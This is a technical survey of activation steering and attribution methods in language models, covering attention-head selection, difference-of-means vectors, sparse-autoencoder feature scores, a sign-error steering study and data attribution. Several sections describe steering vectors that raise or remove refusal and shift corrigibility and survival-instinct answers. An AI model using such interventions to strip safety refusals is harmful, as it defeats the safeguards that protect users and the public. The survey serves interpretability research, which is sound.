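The probes were useful for choosing heads but gave poor steering directions. A probe's weights only have to separate the two groups, and they may do so partly by cancelling out noise, so they needn't point from one group's average to the other's. Steering only the selected heads instead of all heads helped about as much as switching from the probe's direction to the one between the averages. But this doesn't show whether the 48 selected heads work better than 48 others would. Wang and Veitch made that kind of comparison and found that the selected heads' advantage mostly disappeared once they optimised the intervention.

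The selected heads, directions and steering strength also raised multiple-choice accuracy on questions that were not used to select them, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

The recipe has been less reliable in other models. When Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B in *REAL*, the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell from 39.5% to 30.7%. They suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

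Their alternative replaces the linear probe with a non-linear score. For each head, a small autoencoder turns the activation into a short sequence of codes, and is trained to push the codes for true and false answers apart. Two small models learn which sequences are typical of true answers and which of false ones. The head's score is how well the ratio of the two models' probabilities separates true answers from false ones, measured by AUROC. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top 48 heads on this score barely overlapped with the top 48 from linear probes. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering the new heads, still along difference-of-means directions, raised accuracy to 45.6%.

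Zhan and colleagues also steer higher-scoring heads more strongly. When they steered every head in Llama2-7B-Chat equally, accuracy fell from 28.5% to 17.8%. Weighting each head's steering by its score raised accuracy to 31.4%, so the scores were useful even when every head was steered. With this weighting, the method beat ITI at every steering strength tested. At each method's best strength, it reached 42.8% and ITI reached 35.2%, a wider gap than the 37.0% and 32.8% in the main comparison. The newly selected heads also improved results on two other question-answering datasets without retuning.

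### The difference of means in the residual stream

Most steering work skips the search for heads and adds one vector to the residual stream at a single layer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes the vector from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. The difference then includes everything else that distinguishes the two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs instead:

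v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer "A" and the other with "B". One letter matches the behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other matches the opposite behaviour. The vector a is the residual stream at the answer letter.

The prompts differ only in that letter, but the difference mixes the behaviour with the letter. Suppose showing the behaviour contributes b to the difference and having "A" instead of "B" contributes l. A question whose matching answer is "A" gives b + l, and one whose matching answer is "B" gives b − l. If both kinds of question are equally common, the l terms cancel in the average, leaving b.

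Panickssery and colleagues chose which layer to steer by testing every layer at steering strengths of 1 and −1. For seven behaviours, the largest effects were around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They used the same 50 questions to choose the layer and to measure the effect, which can make the effect look larger than it is. The best layers were similar across behaviours, which suggests that this bias was small.

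A correlational score would have led them close to the best layer. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, examples with and without the behaviour began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in the 7B model, the clusters appeared at layer 10, three layers before the best layer for steering. With only a few dozen layers, though, a sweep takes little compute and measures the steering effect directly. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also sweeps every layer, in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

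The direction works for most of the seven behaviours. In the 13B model, a dose of 1 raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility (accepting correction or changes) and from 0.35 to 0.63 for survival instinct. For sycophancy, however, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 at a dose of 1 and to 0.56 at a dose of −1.

Researchers rarely give a reason for their choice of token positions. Panickssery and colleagues read the vector at the answer letter but add it at every position after the prompt, while "Scaling laws for activation steering" adds it at every position. "What Does Activation Steering Control?" (2026) treats reading and adding as separate choices. It uses the last position before the answer for both, and fixes the direction, layer, position and dose before testing on new answer formats.

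Researchers nearly always choose the dose by sweeping over a range of values, and the quality of the text limits how large it can be. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger doses made open-ended answers worse, according to both human readers and GPT-4. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a constant dose also doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. If two prompts start at 1 and 4 along the refusal direction, adding 3 takes them to 4 and 7, so the result still depends on where each prompt started.

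### Features that detect and features that produce

With a sparse autoencoder, choosing a direction means picking from a ready-made dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steer by raising one feature's activation, which moves the residual stream along the feature's direction:

fᵢ ← fᵢ + s · a_max

Here a_max is the highest activation of any feature on the prompt, and s is a factor that sets the dose.

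Researchers have usually chosen a feature to steer with by reading the texts that activate it. This shows what the feature detects, but steering depends on how later layers use the feature's direction, and the two can differ. Arad and colleagues steered a Gemma-2 model with a layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary". When they applied it after the words "She saw a" at a high steering strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers seem to use this feature to identify the most recent word. Steering with a layer 22 feature that promotes the word "hair" worked much better, producing a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

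Arad and colleagues define two scores to separate the two roles. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most when that direction is multiplied by the model's final matrix, skipping the layers in between (a technique called the logit lens).

The input score uses a sample of texts on which the feature is strongly active. In each text, they find the token where the feature is most active:

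input score = (number of these tokens that are on the list) / (number of these tokens)

For example, 37 matches out of 45 would give 0.82, the score of the "primary" feature.

For the output score, they steer with a factor of 10 on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With r for its rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

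P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Because the vocabulary is so large, the first factor is close to 1 for any token ranked near the top. The score is therefore roughly the probability that steering gives to the feature's own tokens. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. One forward pass per feature is enough because the unsteered term is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

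Across 6,800 randomly chosen features in Gemma-2-2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Some features that scored high on both steered oddly. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

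Arad and colleagues used AxBench to test whether the output score helps. This benchmark of steering methods scores text from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The table shows the average score for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
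| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold gain is relative to AxBench's published figures. The score rose by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with the paper's own unfiltered run. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature removes its concept from the average. The output score is good at identifying features that will steer poorly, but it doesn't supply better features for the concepts that are removed.

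### Correlations and gradients

Guo and colleagues (the group that compared gradients with probes) tested how well the usual discovery scores predict the effects of steering. For each task, they took the ten features with the largest probe coefficients, giving 380 feature-task pairs across four models. They steered each feature by a quarter of a standard deviation in both directions and measured the change in the answer's log probability.

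The gradient estimate had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size. The probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large, and 21% to 50% of them had the wrong sign, depending on the model. But these steps were tiny, changing the answer's probability by a median of 0.02% to 0.09% of its value (for example, from 0.4000 to about 0.4001 or 0.4004). A gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change, so near-perfect agreement here mainly confirms that the calculation is correct.

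The larger doses are more informative for anyone who wants to change what a model writes. When Guo and colleagues pushed each feature by its highest observed activation, the gradient estimate still had the right sign in 93–98% of cases. At five times that dose, the estimate was off by more than half its size for 39–74% of features, depending on the model and how they picked the features.

As the dose grows, the gradient's ranking of candidate features deteriorates in the same way. At a moderate dose, equal to the highest activation, the gradient ranked the most responsive feature first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task. The probe coefficient did so in 1 and a statistical test of each feature's importance in 3, while picking at random would succeed in about 3. At five times that dose, the gradient succeeded in only 5, slightly more than chance.

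They also compared the rules on held-out prompts, using each rule to select up to ten features per task and then switching those features off. Features chosen by gradient changed the answer more than those chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also changed it more than those chosen by the importance test in 23, although the average advantage over that test could be due to the choice of tasks. The comparison favors the gradient rule, which picks features by the predicted effect of switching them off. Also, a bigger change in one answer's probability isn't necessarily better steering.

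### Token confidence and decoder geometry

A feature may also be worth steering if it changes the model's predictions a lot in any way at all. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measure this with what they call token confidence, the negative average log probability of the k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

One rule for choosing features is to amplify a single feature, compute the change in C, and prefer features that change C by a large amount in either direction. Unlike the output score, this rule doesn't check which tokens become more likely.

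Wang and colleagues interpret a lower C as greater confidence, which isn't always right. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 give C = 1.15, while the more confident prediction of 0.9 and 0.05 gives 1.55. The error doesn't affect their selection, because they rank features by the absolute size of the change.

They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored steering as AxBench does.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
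|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Token confidence beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline gain of 52.52% is larger than all three, perhaps because it averages the percentage gains of individual SAEs. Wang and colleagues also divided the ranked features into tiers, steered with each tier, and kept the best one for each SAE, so part of the gain may come from choosing the tier after seeing the results.

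They also tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Interpretability didn't predict how much an SAE gained from feature selection (correlation of −0.069).

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses the SAE's geometry to predict the dose a feature needs before running the model. Its main measure is neighbour density, a feature's average cosine similarity to the 50 closest directions in the SAE's dictionary. If a neighbour has a similarity of 0.6, adding 5 units of the feature also adds about 3 units along the neighbour. When the neighbours promote the same behaviour, a smaller dose should be enough.

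Khan and colleagues defined the required dose as the smallest one that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. This dose's rank correlation with density was −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.288 in Gemma-2-2B at the same layer, and about −0.2 at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, geometry predicted whether a feature would reach the threshold but not how large a dose it needed. Even in the Gemma models, density was useful only for ranking features and explained almost none of the variation in dose. Features in crowded regions may also need smaller doses because the push spreads to other features. The study left side effects for later work.

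### Tests on new features and models

Researchers have tested all four of these rules for choosing SAE features to some extent on new material, but they decided more in advance in some tests than in others.

| Rule | Test on new material | Choices made after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Output score | New instructions; later, new SAEs and a new model | The dose for each feature, using separate instructions |
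| Gradient | Held-out prompts in four models | The design of the comparison with other rules |
| Token confidence | New instructions, three models | The best tier for each SAE |
| Neighbour density | Repeated in Llama-3.1-8B, partly failed in Qwen3-8B | None for the measure itself, but the features had already passed an output-effect filter |

The output score has the best independent support. Arad and colleagues tested it only on Gemma-2 models. Wang and colleagues, who had no reason to favour it, then used it as a baseline, with SAEs they had trained themselves and a model from another family. It raised the steering score by about 70–80% in all three models. Guo and colleagues planned the small-step steering test before seeing any results, but added the larger doses and the comparison of selection rules later.

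Even a well-chosen SAE feature can miss most of a concept. Mueller and colleagues found that probes generally needed about ten SAE features to reach their best performance at predicting a concept, so steering only one feature uses just part of what the SAE has learned about the concept.

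## Why a well-located behaviour can resist steering

Researchers can find the layers that produce a behaviour and still fail to change it by steering there. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied one kind of mistake in five open models. They used the same localization procedure and the same intervention on each model, but the results varied widely.

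The mistake is a single wrong sign in the middle of a long calculation. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is a sum of four terms with alternating signs. It got every product right but wrote a minus before the third term where it needed a plus, which turned −120 into +120 and made the sum 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323 instead of 83.

The second task was integration by parts, a calculus technique that brings in a new minus sign each time one applies it. Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 solutions to the two tasks, some with a sign error and some correct. They used 1,000 of these to choose the layers, the steering direction and the pass marks for six predictions about each model. They fixed the predictions before scoring the other 2,253 solutions, and 23 of the 29 predictions with a pass mark came true. (The steering test for Llama on determinants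 was a later addition.)

### Finding the layers and subtracting the sign

To find where a model settles on a sign, Agarwal and colleagues replayed its solution exactly as written, up to the token just before the sign. Feeding a model fixed text in this way is called teacher forcing. At that token they applied the logit lens (the model's final matrix) to the residual stream after each layer. For every layer this gives a lead:

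lead = logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

The layer with the largest lead counts as the location of the decision, and it counts as late if it is in the last quarter of the network.

They then used direct logit attribution to see which MLP blocks contributed most to the lead, and picked two late layers in each model to steer. In the 40-layer Phi-4, these were layers 37 and 39.

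The steering direction comes from the final matrix. Subtracting its row for "+" from its row for "−", adjusting for the model's final rescaling step and setting the length to one gives a direction d. The intervention changes the output h of each chosen MLP block at that one token:

h ← h − α(h · d)d

This differs from adding a fixed vector because the size of the change depends on what the layer was contributing. If a layer's output has a component of 2 along d, a dose of 1 removes it and a dose of 3 turns it into −4. If the layer was instead pushing towards plus, with a component of −2, a dose of 3 turns that into a push of 4 towards minus.

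### Similar locations, different responses

The table shows how often the decision was late, and how many minus signs, wrong or correct, changed to plus in held-out faulty solutions at a dose of 3. Nearly all of these changes corrected an error, except in Llama and Mistral on determinants, where about a fifth of the changes across both batches replaced a correct sign.

| Model | Late, determinants | Late, integration | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integration |
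|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 70% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 97% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 100% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 100% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

Phi-4 had the highest share of late decisions on determinants and tied for the highest on integration, but it was by far the hardest to steer. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that steering would fail on Phi-4. However, they set their pass marks using the first batch of solutions, in which Phi-4 had already resisted steering, so their correct prediction is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the failure from the location alone.

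The shares of late decisions look more uniform than they are because they leave out solutions where the final lead was under 2 logits, which removes about a third of the determinant errors. When Agarwal and colleagues counted every held-out determinant error against the cut-off they had fixed for each model, the share was 43% for Gemma, 52% for Mistral, 61% for Qwen, 79% for Llama and 95% for Phi-4. Phi-4 still has the highest share, so the mismatch with steering remains, but the behaviour was not equally well located in the other four models.

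In the two batches combined, the sign direction d flipped 294 of 923 cases, while a random direction of matching size flipped 1. This rules out general disturbance as the cause of the flips. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because d comes from the two matrix rows that produce the logits for plus and minus. A push along d in the last few layers therefore changes the gap between those logits almost by definition, whereas a random direction with thousands of entries is nearly perpendicular to d.

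### A direction for "minus", with nothing in it for "wrong"

Agarwal and colleagues also applied the intervention at the same strength to correct solutions. In Llama, it changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants to plus and none of the 72 correct plus signs. In Qwen, it changed 66 of 159 correct minus signs and none of the 29 correct plus signs. The direction encodes that a sign is minus, and the intervention removes correct minus signs as well as wrong ones.

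Activation patching supports the same conclusion. If the chosen layers held some trace of the mistake, copying their average activation from correct solutions into faulty ones should repair it. In Llama, this seemed to fix 27 of 189 cases at layer 79. But the correct solutions contained a different mix of plus and minus signs than the faulty ones, and when Agarwal and colleagues used only correct solutions with the same sign as the faulty one, the number fell to 8 at layer 79 and was zero at layer 77.

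Mistral doesn't fit the pattern. The intervention broke 42 of its 53 correct plus signs on determinants and 79 of 85 on integration. This is consistent with the formula, because a dose of 3 reverses whatever a layer contributes, including a push towards plus. Correct plus signs in Llama may have survived only because their leads were large. The median lead across all correct determinant solutions was 26 logits.

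### Large margins

Whether an intervention changes the sign a model writes depends on the original sign's logit lead. Suppose minus leads plus by 3 logits in model A. Two late layers contribute 2 logits each to that lead, and the rest of the network contributes −1. Removing the two layers' contributions reduces the lead by 4 logits to −1, so the model writes plus.

In Model B, minus leads plus by 17.8 logits, Phi-4's median lead on determinant errors in the first batch. Fifteen layers contribute equally, about 1.19 logits each. Subtracting 4 logits leaves a lead of 13.8, so the odds against plus are still about a million to one. Removing two layers' contributions would reduce the lead by only 2.4 logits. Reducing it to zero through those two layers would take a dose of 7.5.

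At a dose of 3, model B keeps 60% of its lead. Phi-4 kept about 58% on determinants under the strongest standard version of the edit. The match is partly luck, because Phi-4's layers don't contribute equally. The edit had a large effect on Phi-4's lead, lowering it by 8.8 logits on average, compared with 4.5 for Llama on the same task, but Llama's signs flipped far more often. Across both tasks, only two errors in Phi-4's first batch flipped at standard doses, and they had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

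Much higher doses had some effect. At a dose of 12, steering layer 37 alone flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors. Agarwal and colleagues also set the dose for each case based on its measured response, which flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

The median lead was 17.3 logits across Qwen's ten integration errors. In most other sets of errors it was between 5.5 and 7.5 logits, and in Mistral it was 3 or less. Three of the ten Qwen errors still flipped at a dose of 3, so a large lead makes steering harder but not impossible.

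Agarwal and colleagues argue that a map of where a behaviour is located doesn't show margins or redundancy. That is true if the map records only the depth of the decision. But anyone can read the margin from the model's ordinary output, and direct logit attribution had already spread Phi-4's credit over fifteen MLP blocks. The two layers they steered held only 19% of the positive MLP credit on determinants and 26% on integration. Although Phi-4's sign was easy to locate by depth, it was hard to pin to particular layers, which was a warning that steering two of them might not work.

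### Redundancy and self-repair

A behaviour is redundant if several components produce it and it persists when any one of them is removed. Self-repair is a stronger condition, in which the remaining components change their output to make up for the one removed. Both make a behaviour resistant to steering, and they are easy to confuse.

In Llama, the written sign led by an average of 14.6 logits on held-out integration errors. Removing the sign component from the most important layer lowered the lead by 3.5, and removing it from five layers at once lowered it by 7.1. Removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by an average of 0.3. In the other four models, removing it from any single layer lowered the average lead by no more than 0.63.

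These results show redundancy, but they are weaker evidence of the self-repair that Agarwal and colleagues infer from them. In Qwen, for example, removing the most important layer alone lowered the lead on determinants by 0.46 logits, so the separate effects of five layers could add up to at most 2.3. Removing all five together lowered it by 2.5, and the sum of their separate effects could account for nearly all of that.

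Phi-4's behaviour is harder to explain as a sum of component contributions. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the outputs of the fifteen MLP blocks with the highest attribution scores with their averages. The lead fell by only 1.3 logits out of 17.8 on determinants, and rose by 2.2 on integration. Later components may have compensated for the change. The averages may also have preserved some of the blocks' effect, because an average over solutions that mostly contain minus signs would favour minus.

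*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes one way that compensation might work more generally. It maps regions in which the later layers amplify small changes relatively little, with separate regions for English, Chinese and Greek. If later layers damp changes that stay inside a region, a steering vector has to move the activation out of it to have much effect. Steering Llama 3.1 towards Chinese produced Chinese characters 59% of the time and characters from other scripts 17% of the time. Nobody has mapped such regions for the sign errors, so the connection is only a suggestion.

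### Layers that push in opposite directions

Steering can also leave an opposing layer in place. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78, which Agarwal and colleagues call stamps, push towards a minus sign regardless of which sign the model then writes. Layer 77 pushes the other way, most strongly when the model writes plus. The push at layer 78 was already present before instruction tuning. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that it comes from written mathematics, where negative numbers have a sign but positive ones usually don't.

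Llama's layer 79 is what the paper calls an amplifier, a layer that supports whichever sign is already ahead. A stamp favours minus whether the model writes minus or plus. The paper distinguishes the two by comparing a layer's contribution in each case.

They conclude that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers, and propose using the distinction to predict which models will respond. Their results don't support this well. Llama has the clearest amplifier but was the most steerable model on integration, while Qwen has the clearest stamp but was the second least steerable on both tasks. The distinction predicts side effects better. Subtraction flipped none of the 104 wrong plus signs in Qwen's determinant solutions but 29 of 68 in Llama's.

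### Training pairs that disagree

The sign direction comes directly from the model's weights, but most steering vectors are averages over pairs of examples, and the pairs can themselves cause problems. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for properties of the pairs that predict which vectors will be unreliable. The thesis tests difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, including some known to respond well to steering and some known to respond badly.

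Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where the differences from individual pairs agreed more closely with the final steering vector, measured by cosine similarity. Suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.98 to it. Two other pairs might give (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average is again (1, 0), but each similarity is only 0.45. The two steering vectors are identical, so you can only tell that the second represents its examples poorly by checking the individual pairs.

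The other predictor is how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering direction. If the two groups overlap a lot, moving an activation along that direction is less likely to take it from one group to the other. Braun takes both results as a sign that some behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction, so no steering strength would make the vector reliable.

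Seven types of training prompt produced steering vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions, but the vectors worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the behaviour or the method than from the wording of the prompts. The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model.

### Tracing the effect of a steering vector

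Running attribution on the steered model can also show which later components transmit the steering vector's effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this for vectors that affect refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared activations on the same text with and without the vector, whereas ordinary patching compares two prompts. They then used integrated gradients to score every connection between components after the steered layer.

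About 8–11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect. Cheng and colleagues compared vectors built by different methods in two models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10–0.42, but the connections they acted through overlapped by around 90%. A connection set found with one vector also worked for the others. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and do nearly the same thing, which may partly explain why Braun's prompt types performed alike.

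The vectors acted mainly through what attention heads copy and through MLP blocks, and had little influence on where the heads attend. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced performance by about 9%. *Whose Effect Is It?* had similarly reported that most of the effect of swapping a model's state remained after freezing the attention weights.

Cheng and colleagues traced only cases where steering worked. Their method could also help explain failures like Phi-4's, by showing whether the push fades on the way or arrives but is too small.

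### Forecasting whether a site will respond

A reliable forecast of where steering works would save people from testing every layer and strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes one that needs no intervention. At each layer, Billa applies the logit lens to a set of prompts and records how often the correct answer ranks first. Billa expects adding a vector to work at layers where the model's unembedding matrix can already decode the concept.

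Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with its largest steering effect, depending on the model. A trained probe didn't help in choosing a layer, because it identified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

Part of that correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without those concepts, it fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed above 0.8 in three others. The 24 concepts also had matching prompt formats and group sizes. In an earlier comparison of more varied tasks, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The rule picked the best layer or close to it on four of five tasks, but on the fifth it picked a layer with 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

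The forecast doesn't account for how far the top answer is ahead of the others, as Phi-4 shows. The model's late layers gave a very clear logit-lens reading, but the measure records only which answer ranks first.

In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts made before any intervention with forecasts based on a small trial dose. They built steering directions for 3,000 questions and measured how each direction changed the model's preference between a right and a wrong answer. They also checked for damage to related facts and to general abilities. They counted an effect only if it was larger than 95% of those from random directions.

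In Qwen3-1.7B, even the best kind of direction affected its target for only 13.1% of questions at the better layer, compared with 9.5% for random directions. Jing and colleagues then tried to predict which directions would work at higher doses. Using the model's initial confidence and basic facts about the question and method, they got an AUROC of 0.66 on a subset of 500 questions (0.5 is chance). Adding localization scores raised it to 0.68. Adding the response to a much lower dose, 0.1, raised it to 0.80. Two other models showed the same pattern.

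Using the forecasts to pick a dose for each direction, or to leave the model alone, cut damage to related facts from 6.0% with one fixed dose to 1.8% when the aim was to suppress an answer. It also meant not steering in 45% of cases. The trial responses were much less useful for predicting the success of ROME edits, so a site that responds well to steering isn't necessarily a good place to change the weights.

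A third forecast is made after the model has started writing. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts from "contains emojis" to "responds in the persona of a caring peer". Another model labelled each answer as showing too little of the concept, successful, or incoherent. To predict the label, Fan and colleagues let the steered model generate up to six tokens, ran the same tokens through the unsteered model, and trained a classifier on the differences between the two sets of activations.

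For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's average F1 score across the three outcomes was about 0.8 on concepts it had seen and 0.72 on new ones (1 is perfect). It correctly identified 87–93% of incoherent answers but misclassified 20–37% of the successes as too weak. Trying doses in its recommended order still found a working dose almost as often as trying every dose, while generating only 11% as many tokens.

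Both forecasts that use a trial run require steering the model first, so they are closer to quick tests than to predictions based on where the behaviour is located. For now, the practical advice is to use attribution to shortlist candidates and then try steering them weakly.

### One token in a fixed text

Most of these experiments measure a single token, or a preference between set answers, after text that the model cannot change. In the sign study, a flip means only that plus overtook minus at one position, and the model may still not have reached the right determinant. Agarwal and colleagues let the models continue in a few cases, and the results agreed with the single-token test. But the solutions ran to about 4,000 characters and, at high doses, often had no readable final answer, so the team couldn't score them on a larger scale.

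Results are more modest when researchers look at whole answers. Jing and colleagues found that shifting a model's preference could change the text it wrote without reliably turning wrong answers into right ones. In Fan and colleagues' tests, only 11–23% of steered answers succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures average across all doses, including many that were plainly too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen dose would do better. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to produce, although they are among the easiest to describe.

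Correcting signs in practice also requires knowing which ones to change. Agarwal and colleagues knew because they had the correct answers. Someone without those answers who applied the edit at every minus sign in Llama's determinant solutions would probably spoil most of the correct ones.

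## Attribution to training examples and input tokens

Researchers can also trace a behaviour to training examples or to words in the prompt, giving each a score for its influence. Scores for training examples can help them decide what to make the model unlearn, which texts to build a steering vector from, or what to delete before retraining. Scores for input tokens can help them decide where in a text to read or change the activations. Neither kind of score identifies a part of the model to edit.

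### Scores for training examples

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct method. One trains the model on all the data, trains it again without one example, and takes the change in the output as that example's score. Scoring a million examples this way takes a million extra training runs.

The influence function estimates the same change without retraining. Let φ be a number that measures the behaviour, ℓ(z) the model's loss on training example z, and H the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the training loss. Then

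influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) measures how the loss on z changes with each weight. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the weights if z counted slightly more in training, and taking the dot product with ∇φ converts that shift into a change in behaviour. The inverse Hessian shrinks the shift in directions where the training loss rises steeply, because moving the weights that way would raise the loss on other examples. Multiplying the influence of z by −1/N estimates the effect of removing it from a set of N examples.

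For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, always predicts θ, and is trained on the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 11 with the loss ½(θ − z)² for each number z. Training sets θ to their average, 5. If φ is the prediction, ∇φ and H are both 1. The loss gradient for the example 11 is 5 − 11 = −6, so its influence is 6, and the estimated effect of removing it is −6/4 = −1.5. Retraining without it gives an average of 3, so the true effect is −2. With thousands of examples, the estimated and true effects would be almost equal.

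The effects of single examples don't simply add up. Removing only the 4 raises the prediction by 0.33. Adding the two leave-one-out effects gives a fall of 1.67, but removing both the 4 and the 11 actually lowers the prediction by 2.5. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several studies that found the same problem with summed scores. The problem matters because a repair may remove thousands of examples at once.

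The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which isn't true of language models, and H is far too large to compute. Researchers therefore use approximations. EK-FAC, a common one, treats each weight matrix separately. Other approximations drop H and measure how closely the gradients for the training example and the behaviour align.

Datamodels, a third approach, apply COAR's linear regression to training examples instead of components. Each trial trains a new model on a random subset of the data, and the fitted regression weights are the examples' scores. TRAK gets similar estimates from far fewer runs, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their position paper on attribution. *STRIDE* (2026) uses steering for attribution. It replaces each retrained model with a small steering operator on the same frozen model.

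Repetition is a problem for many of these scores because if fifty web pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes little. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested existing methods on data with known sources and found that both repeated facts and distracting text made them less accurate. The share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when only the relevant tokens were scored instead of whole documents.

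### Unlearning high-scoring examples

The quantity H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/N in the influence function estimates how removing z would change the weights. An editor could add this estimated change directly to the weights. In the example, this would move θ from 5 to 3.5.

Unlearning methods based on this idea usually take many smaller steps. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) combines such steps with a gradient mask over MLP neurons. On TOFU, LLaMA2-7B kept 78.0% of the answers it was meant to retain with the mask, compared with 72.3% without it. But it still gave 20.0% of the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 10.3% without the mask.

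TOFU supplies the list of examples to forget, so the experiment doesn't test whether data attribution can find them. Attribution would be most useful when a model behaves badly and nobody knows which examples caused it.

### Choosing examples for a steering vector

A difference-of-means vector depends on the texts that go into the two averages. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose taking these texts from the model's fine-tuning data. For refusal, one average covers training prompts the model learned to refuse, and the other covers those it learned to answer.

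The steering vectors came from seven safety datasets, three of which were in the training mixture of Tülu-3-8B. Steerability was the share of prompts on which at least one tested dose produced the desired switch between refusing and complying. This measure is generous because each prompt can have its own best dose. In Tülu, steerability averaged about 0.96 for the three training datasets and 0.89 for the other four.

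The three Tülu datasets may work better because they contain better examples of refusal, rather than because the model was trained on them. In a control experiment, they worked better by an even larger margin (0.91 against 0.82) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but, as far as anyone knows, never trained on any of the seven datasets. Rows that Tülu's developers had left out of one dataset also worked as well as the rows they had used.

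Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had seen. They used membership inference, which often relies on the probability the model assigns to a text. An example can be in the training data and have little effect on the model, so a membership score doesn't measure influence. They pooled the seven datasets and built vectors from the 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers with the highest or lowest membership scores. The table shows the steerability of these vectors.

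| Examples used | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.973 | 0.950 |
| Random selection, ten draws | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Highest combined membership score | 0.979 | 0.837 |
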